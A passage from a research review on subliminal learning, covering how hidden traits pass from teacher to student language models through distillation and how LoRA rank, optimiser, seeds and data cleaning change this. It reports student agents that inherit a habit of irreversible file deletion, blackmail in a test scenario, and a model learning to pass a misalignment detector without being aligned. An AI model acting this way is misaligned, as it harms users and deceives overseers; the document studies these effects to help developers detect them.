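A single direction also seems too simple to account for some traits. Dubiński and colleagues made a teacher that was good at counting letters in a list of words. Students trained on its answers to unrelated instructions counted correctly up to 59.8% of the time, compared with 27.3% for the original model. The best steering vector the researchers found reached only 48.8%, and it got no counts right when the true count was outside the range used in training.

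Findings also conflict for prompted teachers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that students imitate a steering vector if the teacher was steered, but not if it was only prompted. Blank and colleagues found imitation in both cases. The steering account is therefore safest to apply to steered teachers and simple preferences.

Steering may also produce teachers that pass on their traits unusually well. Morgulis and Hewitt found in *Subliminal Steering* (2026) that steered teachers passed on traits far more reliably than prompted ones, and could even pass on specific multi-word phrases. König and colleagues steered their teachers, so their transfer ratios may overestimate transfer from a teacher that acquired the same behaviour another way.

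#### The optimiser

The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one step size for every weight. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, the usual choice for language models, give each weight its own step size, which is smaller for weights whose gradients tend to be large. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, students trained with SGD fitted the numbers about as well as students trained with Adam, but did not acquire the trait.

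They traced this to a small share of the LoRA weights, whose gradients were so large that they dominated the SGD updates and masked the weak signal along the teacher's direction. When the researchers froze those weights and used the same step size for all the others, the trait transferred without Adam.

Adaptive optimisers such as Adam help a trait transfer, but they aren't necessary. Feng and colleagues trained rank-8 students with SGD for 4,500 steps, using a much larger learning rate (the overall step size) than for Adam. The trait transferred when the students saw 100,000 different sequences, but not when they saw the same 10,000 sequences thirty times. The trait did transfer on the repeated sequences when they used a version of Adam. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained Pythia with SGD.

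### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. They trained Qwen2.5-7B students on 10,000 number sequences at a range of ranks and found that the effect rose and then fell as rank increased. When the teacher preferred wolves, students mentioned a wolf in the following shares of their answers, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

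| LoRA rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers that mention a wolf | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

A developer who tested only rank 2 would have concluded that the data made the student *less* fond of wolves. The best rank also depended on the animal. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and those for eagles and owls at rank 64, while the preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. With full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, the effect disappeared. Blank and colleagues found the same in three models. If this held in general, it would reassure developers who train all of a student's weights.

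Transfer doesn't always rise and then fall as LoRA rank increases. Nief and colleagues found that pattern using one learning rate for every rank, but under the usual way of scaling LoRA, low ranks need a larger one. Feng and colleagues reproduced the pattern with cats, then tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. Transfer was then strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily up to rank 256.

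The preference failed to transfer under full fine-tuning because there was too little data. With 10,000 sequences, students at rank 32 and above barely acquired the preference. With 500,000, students at every rank tested acquired it strongly, and so did fully fine-tuned students. The sequences also had to be distinct, since forty passes over the same 10,000 transferred less of the preference to high-rank students than two passes over 25,800.

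Feng and colleagues think that low rank acts as regularisation, meaning that it favours simple changes over complicated ones during training. A high-rank student has enough room to memorise the individual sequences. A low-rank student has less room, but acquiring the teacher's preference is a simple change that helps it fit all the sequences at once. To test this, they kept the rank at 256 and penalised large weights in the adapter. The student then acquired the preference about as strongly as a rank-8 student trained without the penalty, or more strongly. Low rank therefore appears to be one of several ways to strengthen an effect that exists without it.

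This explanation fits a result from *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), which measured how 14 system prompts, some about owls and some neutral, changed the probabilities of 300 responses. A few underlying patterns accounted for most of the variation, so the change that the student has to learn may be simple. More complicated traits may need a higher rank. In a digit-reading experiment like Kitkana and Arora's, Feng and colleagues found the strongest transfer at ranks 8 to 64.

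Other groups have also found transfer outside the range where Nief and colleagues would expect it. Tang and colleagues found it with full fine-tuning of Pythia-160M. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports it in Qwen3-VL, a model that also handles images. Number sequences raised the log-probability of the teacher's preferred answer by an average of 3.87 at rank 8 and 3.42 at rank 256, which are roughly 48-fold and 31-fold increases in probability.

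Nief and colleagues' measurements are still a fair guide to the recipe they used. At each setting, Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the most transfer without making the student incoherent, so their results show how strong the effect can get rather than what a typical developer would see. But full fine-tuning on a large data set is normal in industry. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples for its distilled R1 models, more than the 500,000 sequences that were enough for transfer here. The examples are too different for a direct comparison, but the old null result for full fine-tuning gives little reason to expect no transfer at that scale.

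#### A trait can be present before it shows

In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026), an earlier post on the same experiments, Feng followed one fully fine-tuned student during training. The probability of "cat" as the next word rose smoothly from the start. But when asked for its favourite animal, the student almost never named the cat for the first thousand steps, and then the rate seemed to rise suddenly.

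The sudden jump probably came from the sampling settings, which allowed only the most likely tokens and so excluded "cat" until it became likely enough. A user with different settings could have seen the trait earlier. A test that samples under one such cutoff can therefore give a rate of exactly zero for a rare behaviour that would appear under another. Reading the token probabilities directly avoids this problem when the behaviour consists of one or a few tokens.

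### The base model and its stage of pretraining

Cloud and colleagues' theorem assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights, and most early experiments suggested that transfer requires this too. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* gives one reason for this. If the link between a preference and particular numbers is essentially random, a student can acquire the preference from the numbers only if it has the same random links.

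Blank and colleagues looked for a mismatch of this kind between Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. They steered each model along its own direction for a trait and checked whether this made a teacher's number sequences easier for that model to predict. It did when the sequences came from the same model, but steering OLMo made Qwen's numbers harder to predict. They conclude that each model represents the trait in its own way, so training on one model's numbers wouldn't move the other towards the trait. This evidence is indirect because they did not train a student on the other model's numbers.

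Tang and colleagues compared versions of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model that shared their starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, both or neither. In October 2026 they reported transfer in every pairing they tried. They counted a student as a success if its preference ended up higher than that of every control student.

| What teacher and student shared | Share of students that succeeded | Median rise among those |
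| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared starting weights clearly help, but they aren't necessary. Even between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, 14% of students succeeded, with a largest rise of 19 points. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary text, so a developer who cared about quality would probably have stopped earlier. (Ordinary text can carry a trait between model families more easily than numbers can.)

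The amount transferred also depends on how far the base model has been pretrained. Tang and colleagues took checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) from between steps 25,000 and 143,000 of Pythia's pretraining and made a teacher and a student from each. Transfer was weak at the early checkpoints and then rose sharply, at a point that differed between models.

Pairing teachers and students from different checkpoints showed that passing on a preference and acquiring one are separate abilities. The 85,000-step checkpoint was a fairly good teacher but a poor student. In another experiment, students learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities. Teachers from step 2,000 passed their preference on to much later students, but later teachers, despite having stronger preferences, passed almost nothing to students from step 2,000.

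Model size can have a similar effect. In the same kind of training, Pythia-160M passed its preference on to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. It would therefore be a mistake to use a small or early model as a stand-in for the real student, because it may be bad at acquiring traits.

### Which weights the developer trains

In the letter-counting study, Dubiński and colleagues first used rank-32 LoRA on all the main weight matrices of both models, and the student's accuracy reached 44.1%. When they restricted LoRA to the attention layers, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, the student reached 59.8%, although its teacher was less accurate (95.2% instead of 97.6%). The transfer ratio, measured from the original model's 27.3%, doubled from 0.24 to 0.48. They changed both models' adapters at the same time, so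 we can't tell which change mattered.

A training recipe can also transfer only part of a behaviour. The same team taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, which always came as four whole numbers. Students trained on unrelated text sampled from the teacher learned to answer with four numbers every time, which the original model almost never did, but the numbers were useless. Students trained on the teacher's 32 most likely next tokens at each position, with their probabilities, could explain 38% of the variation in the correct answers, compared with 92% for the teacher. Format and accuracy therefore need to be measured separately, because both recipes transferred the format but only the second transferred any accuracy.

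### Whether the teacher or the student writes the text

Askin and colleagues found in May 2026 that on-policy distillation gives little protection against inheriting a teacher's bad behaviour, even though the student never trains on anything the teacher wrote. They used the misaligned Llama teachers described earlier, which gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. They tested three training methods on the same prompts. The figures in brackets are transfer ratios, calculated here from the 6.7% baseline.

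| Author of the text | What the student learns from | Misaligned answers after training on ordinary requests | After training on mathematics problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | The text itself | 57.6% (0.66) | 25.6% (0.25) |
| Teacher | All next-token probabilities | 71.5% (0.85) | 31.8% (0.33) |
| Student | The teacher's probabilities for the tokens the student wrote | 67.2% (0.79) | 24.5% (0.23) |

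The paper gives 28.0% elsewhere for what appears to be the same comparison as the 31.8%. On ordinary requests, students that wrote their own text were more misaligned than students trained on the teacher's text. The choice of prompts mattered more than the method, since mathematics problems cut the ratio by more than half in each row, even with six times as many examples.

Filtering out misaligned answers during on-policy training removed 15–20% of the samples, but students ended up about as misaligned as they did without the filter. They were therefore not just learning to repeat bad answers they had written themselves.

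Askin and colleagues also varied separately which model wrote the text and which supplied the probabilities. They used two Qwen teachers, one misaligned on medical tutoring and the other on sports summaries. A student that learned from the medical teacher's probabilities gave misaligned answers 52.8% of the time when the medical teacher had also written the text, and 51.7% when the sports teacher had. With the sports teacher's probabilities, the rates were 12.8% on the medical teacher's text and 16.4% on the sports teacher's text. When a student learns from probabilities, a developer should therefore worry most about the model that supplies them, even if a trusted model wrote the text.

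On-policy training may also need less varied data. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, a few hundred different texts, each used many times, gave about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. Feng and colleagues' student models, which learned from sampled numbers, needed far more variety. A small pilot might therefore be informative for on-policy training but misleading for training on sampled numbers.

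### Testing more than one recipe

A null result under one training recipe does not limit how high the rate could be under another. Researchers can't learn much about the cat student at 87% by testing the one at 3%, however many questions they ask it. Testing the exact student that will be deployed avoids this problem until the developer retrains it with different settings. Large effects don't necessarily carry over either, so one found at rank 1 is weak evidence about a fully fine-tuned student.

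Anyone who reports a student's rate should record at least the following settings. The right-hand column lists variations worth trying before relying on a low rate.

| Setting to record | Variation to try |
| --- | --- |
| Exact base model and checkpoint of teacher and student | The real student's base model, if the test used a smaller or earlier one |
| How the teacher acquired the trait, and its prompt and sampling settings | A steered teacher with the same trait |
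| Kind of prompts, number of different examples, number of passes | The full data set; ordinary requests as well as specialised ones |
| Author of the text, and whether the student learns from text or probabilities | The teacher's full next-token probabilities |
| Weights trained, LoRA rank and scaling | A low rank; attention layers only; all weights |
| Optimiser, learning rate, batch size and any penalties | Several learning rates *for each rank* |
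| System prompt and sampling settings in the test | The system prompt from training, since a different one can hide the trait; token probabilities read directly |

Testing every combination of settings is rarely practical. Three ranks, three learning rates, two data sets and two kinds of training signal already require 36 students, and repeating a recipe with a new seed can change the result. Starting from the intended recipe and changing one setting at a time, beginning with the learning rate and the amount of data, takes fewer runs. It also helps to train one student with several settings that favour transfer at once, such as a low rank, a tuned learning rate and the full data set. If that student shows the trait, the data can transmit it, and the low rate under the intended recipe depends on settings that someone may later change.

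## How much identical training runs differ

Even a developer who fixes every setting in that table can't be sure of the result, because the seed alone can move a student's rate by tens of percentage points. In the clearest example, the agent study by Dang and colleagues, students trained with the same settings had rates ranging from 8.8% to 59.8%.

### The deletion experiment

The models in this study are agents, which act by calling software tools. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the 150 deletion tasks, then had this teacher write 400 short plans for 60 harmless jobs, such as recording the results of a load test in a log. The teacher often planned deletions even for these jobs. For example, when asked to record the outcome of an incident review, it planned to delete the review file. A keyword filter discarded such plans, and the student trained for four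 passes on the rest, about 145 plans on average.

The test had 100 ambiguous tasks in which deletion was one of several options. In one task, the only information given was that an account had unusual login activity. Each student attempted every task five times, and the researchers counted how often its first action was destructive. They ran five teacher-student pairings with three seeds each.

| Teacher | Student | Original model | Students, by seed | Mean |
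| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B | Llama 8B | 1.2% | 59.8%, 8.8%, 37.8% | 35.5% |
| Llama 8B | Llama 3B | 3.6% | 28.0%, 21.8%, 0.0% | 16.6% |
| Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | 16.2% | 35.4%, 3.6%, 37.4% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3B | Llama 3B | 3.6% | 16.0%, 2.2%, 14.0% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 1.2% | 22.6%, 5.2%, 20.2% | 16.0% |

The students' mean rate is above the original model's rate in every pairing, as are the rates of 12 of the 15 students. The other three were below it. One Qwen student chose destruction on 3.6% of trials, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen, while the other two students in that pairing more than doubled the original rate. One of the 3B students never chose a destructive action first in 500 trials. The other two students trained with the same recipe had rates above 20%, so a developer who had trained only the first would have seen an apparently excellent safety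 result.

Test noise is much too small to explain these gaps. If we treat all 1,500 trials for the 8B students as independent, the 95% interval for their mean is about 33% to 38%, and two of the three students are far outside it. If we treat the three students as the sample, the standard interval is −28% to 99%. The second interval is the relevant one for predicting the recipe's average effect, but it covers almost every possible rate. Three runs are enough to show that the recipe can raise the rate a lot, but too few to estimate the average rise.

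Small test sets also add noise. The researchers first used 20 tasks, found larger effects, and thought that transfer from the large model to the small one differed from the reverse. With 100 tasks, the two rises were 13.0 and 14.8 percentage points, and the difference had disappeared. The basic effect also appeared in bigger models, where every seed ended above baseline. Students with 14 billion parameters averaged 33.1%, against 3.8% for the original model, and students with 32 billion averaged 22.8%, against 6.6%.

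### What the controls change

Some of the 34-point rise in the 8B students is unrelated to the teacher's preference for deletion. A student whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks chose a destructive action first on 16.4% of the test tasks. The student of the format-matched teacher, which had learned the same 150 tasks with reversible tools, did so on 6.9%.

Dang and colleagues attribute this to the form of the training data. The biased teacher's plans were about 9–14 words long and usually called one tool, while the original model's were about 65 words long and called three or four. The control teachers' plans were short like the biased teacher's. A student trained on such plans learns to take a single action immediately, and sometimes that action is destructive. The rise is therefore smaller when measured against the controls, at 29 points over the format-matched control and 19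 over the random-task control, compared with 34 over the original model.

In a second test, the agents worked over several turns with tools that actually ran, so they could investigate a problem before acting on it.

| Model (8B) | Destructive action first | Episodes ending in destruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Random-task control | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Format-matched control | 4.9% | 11.2% |
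| Student of the deletion-prone teacher | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Both controls now choose a destructive action first about as rarely as the original model, while the deletion-prone teacher's student does so 20 percentage points more often than the format-matched control. This is better evidence of a transferred trait than the larger single-turn figure. It is also closer to what a user would care about, since a third of that student's episodes ended with something irreversibly destroyed. The format-matched control destroyed something in 11.2% of episodes, so a fair estimate of the trait's share is about 23 points. Subtracting only the original model's rate would give 27.5.

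The rise also depends on how many harmless options the agent has. With one alternative to deletion, the original model deleted 77.2% of the time and the students 82.7%, a rise of under 6 points. With five alternatives, the rates were 9.2% and 49.9%, a rise of 41 points for the same students. When deletion was plainly wrong, for instance because an account was under a legal hold, students deleted 0–3% of the time in nearly every condition, but 14.1% in one.

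### Where the variation comes from

In this study, a new seed seems to have changed the teacher and its data as well as the student. For the three 8B runs, the keyword filter removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the teacher's plans, leaving roughly 65, 245 and 130 training examples. The student with the fewest examples had the highest rate (59.8%) and the student with the most had the lowest (8.8%).

In 8 of the 10 trait conditions, rejection rates and the rates at which students showed the trait tended to rise together. This is weak evidence of a link, because chance would produce such a pattern about one time in nine. A teacher with a stronger deletion habit may lose more plans to the filter and also pass on more of the habit, or which prompts survive the filter may itself carry information about the trait. The rejection rate is easy to record, and a high one is a reason to train and test more than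 one student.

The researchers had another language model check the filtered plans for any hint of destruction. It removed one plan, to purge some records, which the keyword filter had missed. After retraining without that example, the 8.8% student's rate rose to 27.8%, the clearest sign of how unstable these runs are. The removal probably changed how the remaining examples fell into batches, which is much like changing the seed, since the bad example is unlikely to have been keeping the student safe. This one student accounts for the entire rise in the three-seed mean from 35.5% to 41.8%.

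Runs don't always vary this much. When Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to prefer reversible actions, its students took them on 76%, 88% and 84% of tasks where the correct action was to delete, compared with 1.0% for the original model. The spread was 12 points, compared with 51 for the deletion students. The filter removed only destructive plans, so the reversible actions stayed in the training data and the students could copy them. Results may vary less when the training data show the trait openly, although this is only one comparison.

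Ordinary fine-tuning also produces moderate differences between runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on harmless instruction data, with five seeds per recipe, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each resulting model fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised the rate substantially in every case. The largest gap they reported between seeds was 73% against 82%, and some of it came from random sampling of the answers. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) removed this sampling noise by always taking the model's most likely token, and reran one recipe with new seeds. Scores varied between runs by about twice the error bar that researchers usually quote.

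In the number-sequence experiments of Nief and colleagues, most of the variation between students came from the seed used to generate the teacher's data, and much less from the seed used to train the student. Retraining on the same data with new seeds therefore captures only the smaller source of variation.

The teacher's own seed can matter even more. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained eight teachers to prefer owls, using the same recipe but a different seed and draw of training examples for each, and asked them to continue number sequences. A filter that kept only numbers removed between 3.5% and 39% of the outputs from six of the teachers. It removed about 98% from the other two, which left almost nothing to train a student on. The researchers then studied three teachers in depth, but they chose two of them because most of their outputs survived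 the filter, so the reported transfer rates are not estimates for a teacher picked at random.

Chance in pretraining may also play a part. The forum post *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* tried every pairing of teacher and student among five versions of one small Pythia model, which differed only in their pretraining seed. The trait was a tendency to write about entertainment. Only two of the five versions taught or learned it well.

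### The chance that at least one student inherits the trait

Suppose each training run produces a student with the trait with probability $q$, independently of the others. All $k$ students are clean with probability $(1-q)^k$, so the chance that at least one has the trait is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If each student has probability $q = 0.1$ of being affected, the chance that at least one of ten students is affected is 65%. But with only three students, there is a 73% chance that none is affected. The table gives the chance of seeing no affected students.

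| Chance per run ($q$) | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.8% | 0.03% | <0.001% |

The bottom row roughly matches the deletion experiment, where 12 of 15 students ended above baseline. A researcher with a single run would still have had about a one-in-five chance of concluding that nothing transferred. When $q$ is 0.1, a researcher needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected student.

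The differences between identical training runs are a good reason for caution about one of the study's more reassuring results. Dang and colleagues also trained three teachers to delete only when the task contained a trigger phrase. The teachers learned this to varying degrees, choosing a destructive action first on 18.4%, 34.8% and 64.4% of triggered tasks and on 6–12% of the others. Their students' rates changed by −0.6, +0.2 and −1.0 percentage points, so none of the students inherited the conditional behaviour. But even if half of all runs transferred the trait, three students in a row would lack it about one time in eight. The researchers add that only half of these teachers' training examples showed destructive behaviour, so the teachers may have learned it too weakly to pass it on.

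The study's positive result on TerminalBench, a set of realistic command-line tasks, is also weak. The trait was giving every user full access to a file. The teacher did this in its first permission command on 43 of 84 tasks, the student on 2 of 26, and the original model on 0 of 85. The student's rate of 7.7% has a 95% interval of about 2% to 24%, which doesn't include variation between seeds because the result comes from one run. Dang and colleagues don't base their claim on it.

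#### When runs are not independent

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but students trained on the same data are not. Suppose 10% of the data sets a teacher might generate carry the trait strongly enough to affect every student trained on them, and the other 90% affect none. If ten students each trained on a different data set, at least one would be affected 65% of the time. If they all trained on the same data set, all ten would be affected 10% of the time and none would be otherwise. Real data lie somewhere in between, but the result from Nief and colleagues suggests that number-sequence experiments are closer to the shared case than the formula assumes.

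A developer who has already generated the training data and will use it regardless should train several students on that same data. Someone who wants to know how risky the whole recipe is, including data generation, needs to generate new data for each run, preferably from a newly trained teacher.

### How few runs the studies have

Studies in this literature typically use three seeds, and many results come from only one. Blank and colleagues plot their main results over three seeds, and Nief and colleagues used six data seeds for most experiments. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports that 53 of 56 students shifted towards the teacher's trait, but it uses five seeds for each animal and colour and only one for each of the other 26 traits. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses one seed for each of its 104 combinations of model and data set. The paper acknowledges that its error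 bars leave out variation between fine-tuning runs. Limited compute is usually the reason for using so few seeds, and repeating all 104 combinations would have needed far more of it.

Changing the random seed can change whether a model counts as misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. They counted a model as misaligned if it scored significantly worse than its copy on a ten-point scale. Two of the 12 models were misaligned with one seed and five with the other. Only the two largest chat models in the set were misaligned with both seeds.

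Part of this disagreement comes from sorting noisy scores into significant and not significant. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.99 points worse with one seed and 2.06 points worse with the other, but only the second difference was significant. A reader who saw only the significance results would think the two runs conflicted, even though the model scored worse in both.

### When to report the mean, the worst run or the spread

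The mean is useful for comparing two recipes or predicting the total over many students, because it weights every run equally, but it is a poor guide to any single student. None of the 8B students had quite the average rate of 35.5%. When the 8B teacher was paired with 3B students, the mean was 16.6%, but two students were above 20% and one was at zero. For a student that has already been trained, its own measured rate matters much more than the mean of students trained the same way.

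The worst run is more useful when a single bad release would be serious, or when many developers will train on the same published data and nobody will test all of their students. But the worst result depends on how many runs there were. If runs of a recipe are interchangeable, each is equally likely to be the worst, so the chance that one more run will be worse than all $k$ earlier ones is $1/(k+1)$, which is 25% after three runs and 9% after ten. A worst result of 59.8% from three runs is therefore not an upper limit, and it should be reported with the number of runs.

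Some effects exist mainly in the worst runs. When Tang and colleagues paired Pythia models that shared neither starting weights nor data order, the 19% of students that beat *every* control student came to 5,010. When they shuffled the labels of students and controls at random, 95% of the shuffles gave 586 or fewer, so the transfer was real even though most students didn't show it. (These runs varied in settings as well as seeds.)

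With three to five runs, listing every result is the simplest and most informative choice. A standard deviation calculated from three students is very uncertain, and it hides whether all three were moderate or one was extreme. The list should include the control students because they also vary between seeds, so the gap between one student and one control reflects chance variation in both.

### Choosing the best-scoring student

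A developer who trains several students and finds that their rates differ can release the one with the lowest rate, and this can help a lot. In the deletion experiment, it would have meant releasing the student at 8.8% instead of one at 37.8% or 59.8%. Each rate comes from 500 trials, so the difference is too large to be sampling noise. But the benefit applies only to that student's weights, and retraining with the same recipe could produce a student anywhere in the same wide range. Even the best student was still well above the original model's 1.2%.

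The gain is much smaller when the students' test results differ mainly by chance. Suppose ten students all misbehave in exactly 1% of answers, and a developer tests each on 300 prompts. There is an 89% chance that the best of them gives at most one bad answer, which makes it look at least three times safer than it is, and a 40% chance that it gives none. The developer can correct for this by testing the chosen student again on new prompts and reporting only the second result.

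The test may also miss the trait in some students. The forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* considers a case where 10% of training attempts produce an aligned model, and 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass a test. If the developer discards each model that fails and trains another until one passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned, by Bayes' rule. The post argues that training a model directly to pass the test would probably leave the chance near 10%, because the model could learn to pass without becoming aligned.

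The same arithmetic applies to seeds. If 80% of students inherit a trait, as roughly happened in the deletion experiment, a student that passes a test of this quality has a 69% chance of being clean, up from 20% before the test. With a weaker test, which clean students are only twice as likely to pass as students that inherited the trait, the chance is 33%.

These gains require that some runs are clean. A commenter on the post points out that attempts may succeed or fail together, and this clearly applies to seeds that share a teacher and a data set. If every student has the trait and each has a 10% chance of passing the test anyway, a developer who trains ten students has a 65% chance of finding at least one that passes, though it is no safer than those that failed. A safety report that leaves out how many students the developer trained and rejected before one passed therefore makes the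 pass look like stronger evidence than it is.

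## What filtering and rewriting the training data remove

A developer who finds a trait in a student can also clean the training data and train again. Deletion removes the suspect examples, replacement has a different model answer the same prompts, and paraphrasing has a different model reword the original teacher's answers. Deletion is the simplest because it needs no second model, but it had no effect on the trait in several of the experiments below.

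For a forecast, it would be convenient if cleaning multiplied the student's rise by a fixed number:

$$s = s_0 + c\,\tau\,(t - t_0)$$

Here $c$ is the share of the inherited rise that remains after cleaning, and $s$ is the student's residual rate of bad behaviour. A $c$ of 1 means the cleaning had no effect, and a $c$ of 0 means the student is back at its baseline. Filtering out 90% of the bad examples does not by itself justify setting $c$ to 0.1.

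A low $c$ does not guarantee a low rate, because the transfer ratio $\tau$ can exceed 1. The Gemini students described earlier blackmailed more often than their teachers. With a transfer ratio of 2, a cleaning step that halves the student's rise still leaves that rise as large as the teacher's.

### Swapping the teacher on fixed prompts

Researchers at Google DeepMind found that deleting examples of an unwanted behaviour from fine-tuning data often failed to remove the behaviour. To find out why, they ran the Gemini 3 Flash experiment described earlier, in which students learned from different models' answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The prompts came from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model. One of the four sets of answers was the original set from that data, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three.

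Besides blackmail and date confusion (doubting that the year is 2026), the team measured negative emotion by repeatedly telling the student that it was wrong and scoring how upset it sounded, from 0 to 10.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the student was trained on Gemini's answers, but not when it was trained on the Olmo data. The prompts were identical, so the difference must come from the answers. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's usual prompts to Olmo's. After that, it depended little on where the answers came from, so replacing the teacher would have done little to reduce it.

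The team then tried five guesses at which small groups of prompts mattered most. One group was the prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date (734 of the 10,000), and another was those where either model played a role (540). The date group mattered for date confusion and the role-play group for blackmail, with the same pattern in both cases.

| Prompts in the group | All other prompts | Trait in the student |
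| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini's answers | Olmo data | Present |
| Olmo data | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Present, almost unchanged |

The value of $c$ was close to 1 when the team deleted these 5–7% of prompts, and close to 0 when they kept the prompts but replaced the answers. A developer who tried only deletion would probably have concluded that these prompts were irrelevant.

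The role-play result is less specific than it looks, because almost every change the team tried affected the blackmail rate. Using Gemini's answers on just 89 prompts raised it. Those prompts all came from a safety data set, and at least one of the models had refused each of them. Only the change involving the date prompts affected date confusion more than the team expected from the amount of data changed.

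### A replication with open models

In 2026 an independent researcher repeated the comparison with open models, using 20,000 prompts from the same Olmo collection. The teacher for blackmail was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmails in nearly every run of the scenario. The student was Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model from another developer. The researcher either deleted the 844 prompts that involved role-play or replaced Gemma's answers to them with answers from a Qwen model that blackmailed in 2% of runs.

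In a second experiment, the student was Llama-3.2-3B and the teacher was a Qwen model that often repeats Chinese state positions on subjects such as Tiananmen. The rate is the share of documented facts that the model denied in its answers to 90 test questions.

| | Blackmail | False statements on China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | about 100% | about 44% |
| Student before training | 4.7% | about 1% |
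| Student, no cleaning | 25.8% | over 30% |
| Student, after deletion | 26.2% | about 35% |
| Student, after using another model's answers | 8.7% | about 5% |

For blackmail, $c$ is 1.02 after deletion and 0.19 after replacement. The small increase after deletion is not meaningful, because the uncleaned figure pools three seeds that ranged from 21% to 31%. The fall to 8.7% after replacement is well outside that range, but the remaining rate is still about four times that of the Qwen model that supplied the new answers.

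In the China experiment, a classifier flagged only 4 of the 20,000 training examples as related to sensitive Chinese subjects, so there was almost nothing to delete. The researcher instead added 660 prompts about China. The student's rate fell to about 5% when an honest model answered them and rose to 48% when the Qwen teacher did. Adding honest answers is a good fix for a known problem, but it works by teaching the right answers on the tested subject, so it gives no assurance about other subjects on which the teacher may be just as unreliable.

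Blackmail did not transfer to every student. After training on Gemma's answers, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen base model blackmailed in 0–1% of runs, and Llama-3.2-3B did so in at most 3%. The Llama result is poor evidence that the data are safe for a larger student, because nearly half of its attempts at the scenario degenerated into gibberish.

The replication also tested a stricter filter. A Gemma teacher prone to negative emotion wrote 20,000 answers, and a judge model flagged 1,011 that showed any trace of it. Deleting every answer flagged in any of three judging passes raised the number of deletions to 1,988. The student's mean score fell from 0.68 to 0.63 on the ten-point scale. The ranges across seeds overlapped, and the score stayed above that of a student with a Llama teacher. The additional deleted answers were nearly all borderline, and the answers left in the data could presumably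 still transmit the trait. An extra check by a language model also failed to lower transfer in Dang and colleagues' deletion experiment.

### Why deletion can leave the rate unchanged

A toy model makes these results less surprising. Suppose the student's behaviour in the blackmail scenario depends on a weighted average over its training answers. Each answer makes the student behave more like the model that wrote it, and answers to role-play prompts get more weight because they resemble the scenario.

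If Gemma wrote every answer in the training data, the average over prompts is 100% Gemma. Deleting the role-play prompts doesn't change that, because Gemma also wrote the remaining answers. Replacing the role-play answers with Qwen's moves the average towards Qwen by those prompts' share of the total weight.

In the replication, replacement removed 81% of the rise. To match that, the 844 role-play prompts would need 81% of the weight and the other 19,156 prompts 19%, so each role-play answer would count about 97 times as much as an ordinary one. This figure is reliable only if the assumption of a simple average holds.

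On this account, deletion should work when the remaining data do not come from the misbehaving teacher or do not push the student towards the trait. Some evidence for this comes from an experiment in which researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations from an unrelated source. A student trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. The researchers then used several methods to pick 6,000 examples to delete.

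| How they chose the deletions | Bad examples deleted | Student's rate | $c$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% | 0.74 |
| Estimated influence on the behaviour | 71% | 12.2% | 0.65 |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 76% | 2.7% | 0.14 |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0% | 0 |

Deleting every bad example also gave 0%, so the baseline here is about zero. Deletion can work, but the share of bad examples that a filter catches predicts $c$ poorly. Catching 76% instead of 71% cut the rate by more than three-quarters. Some of that drop may be variation between runs, and the two methods may also have caught different kinds of bad example.

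The same team got much worse results on ordinary fine-tuning data. They scored 25,000 of Olmo's training examples by how much each contributed to habits such as telling users that their feelings are valid, then deleted the top 10% or 25%. This generally worked no better than deleting the same number at random, with refusal the main exception.

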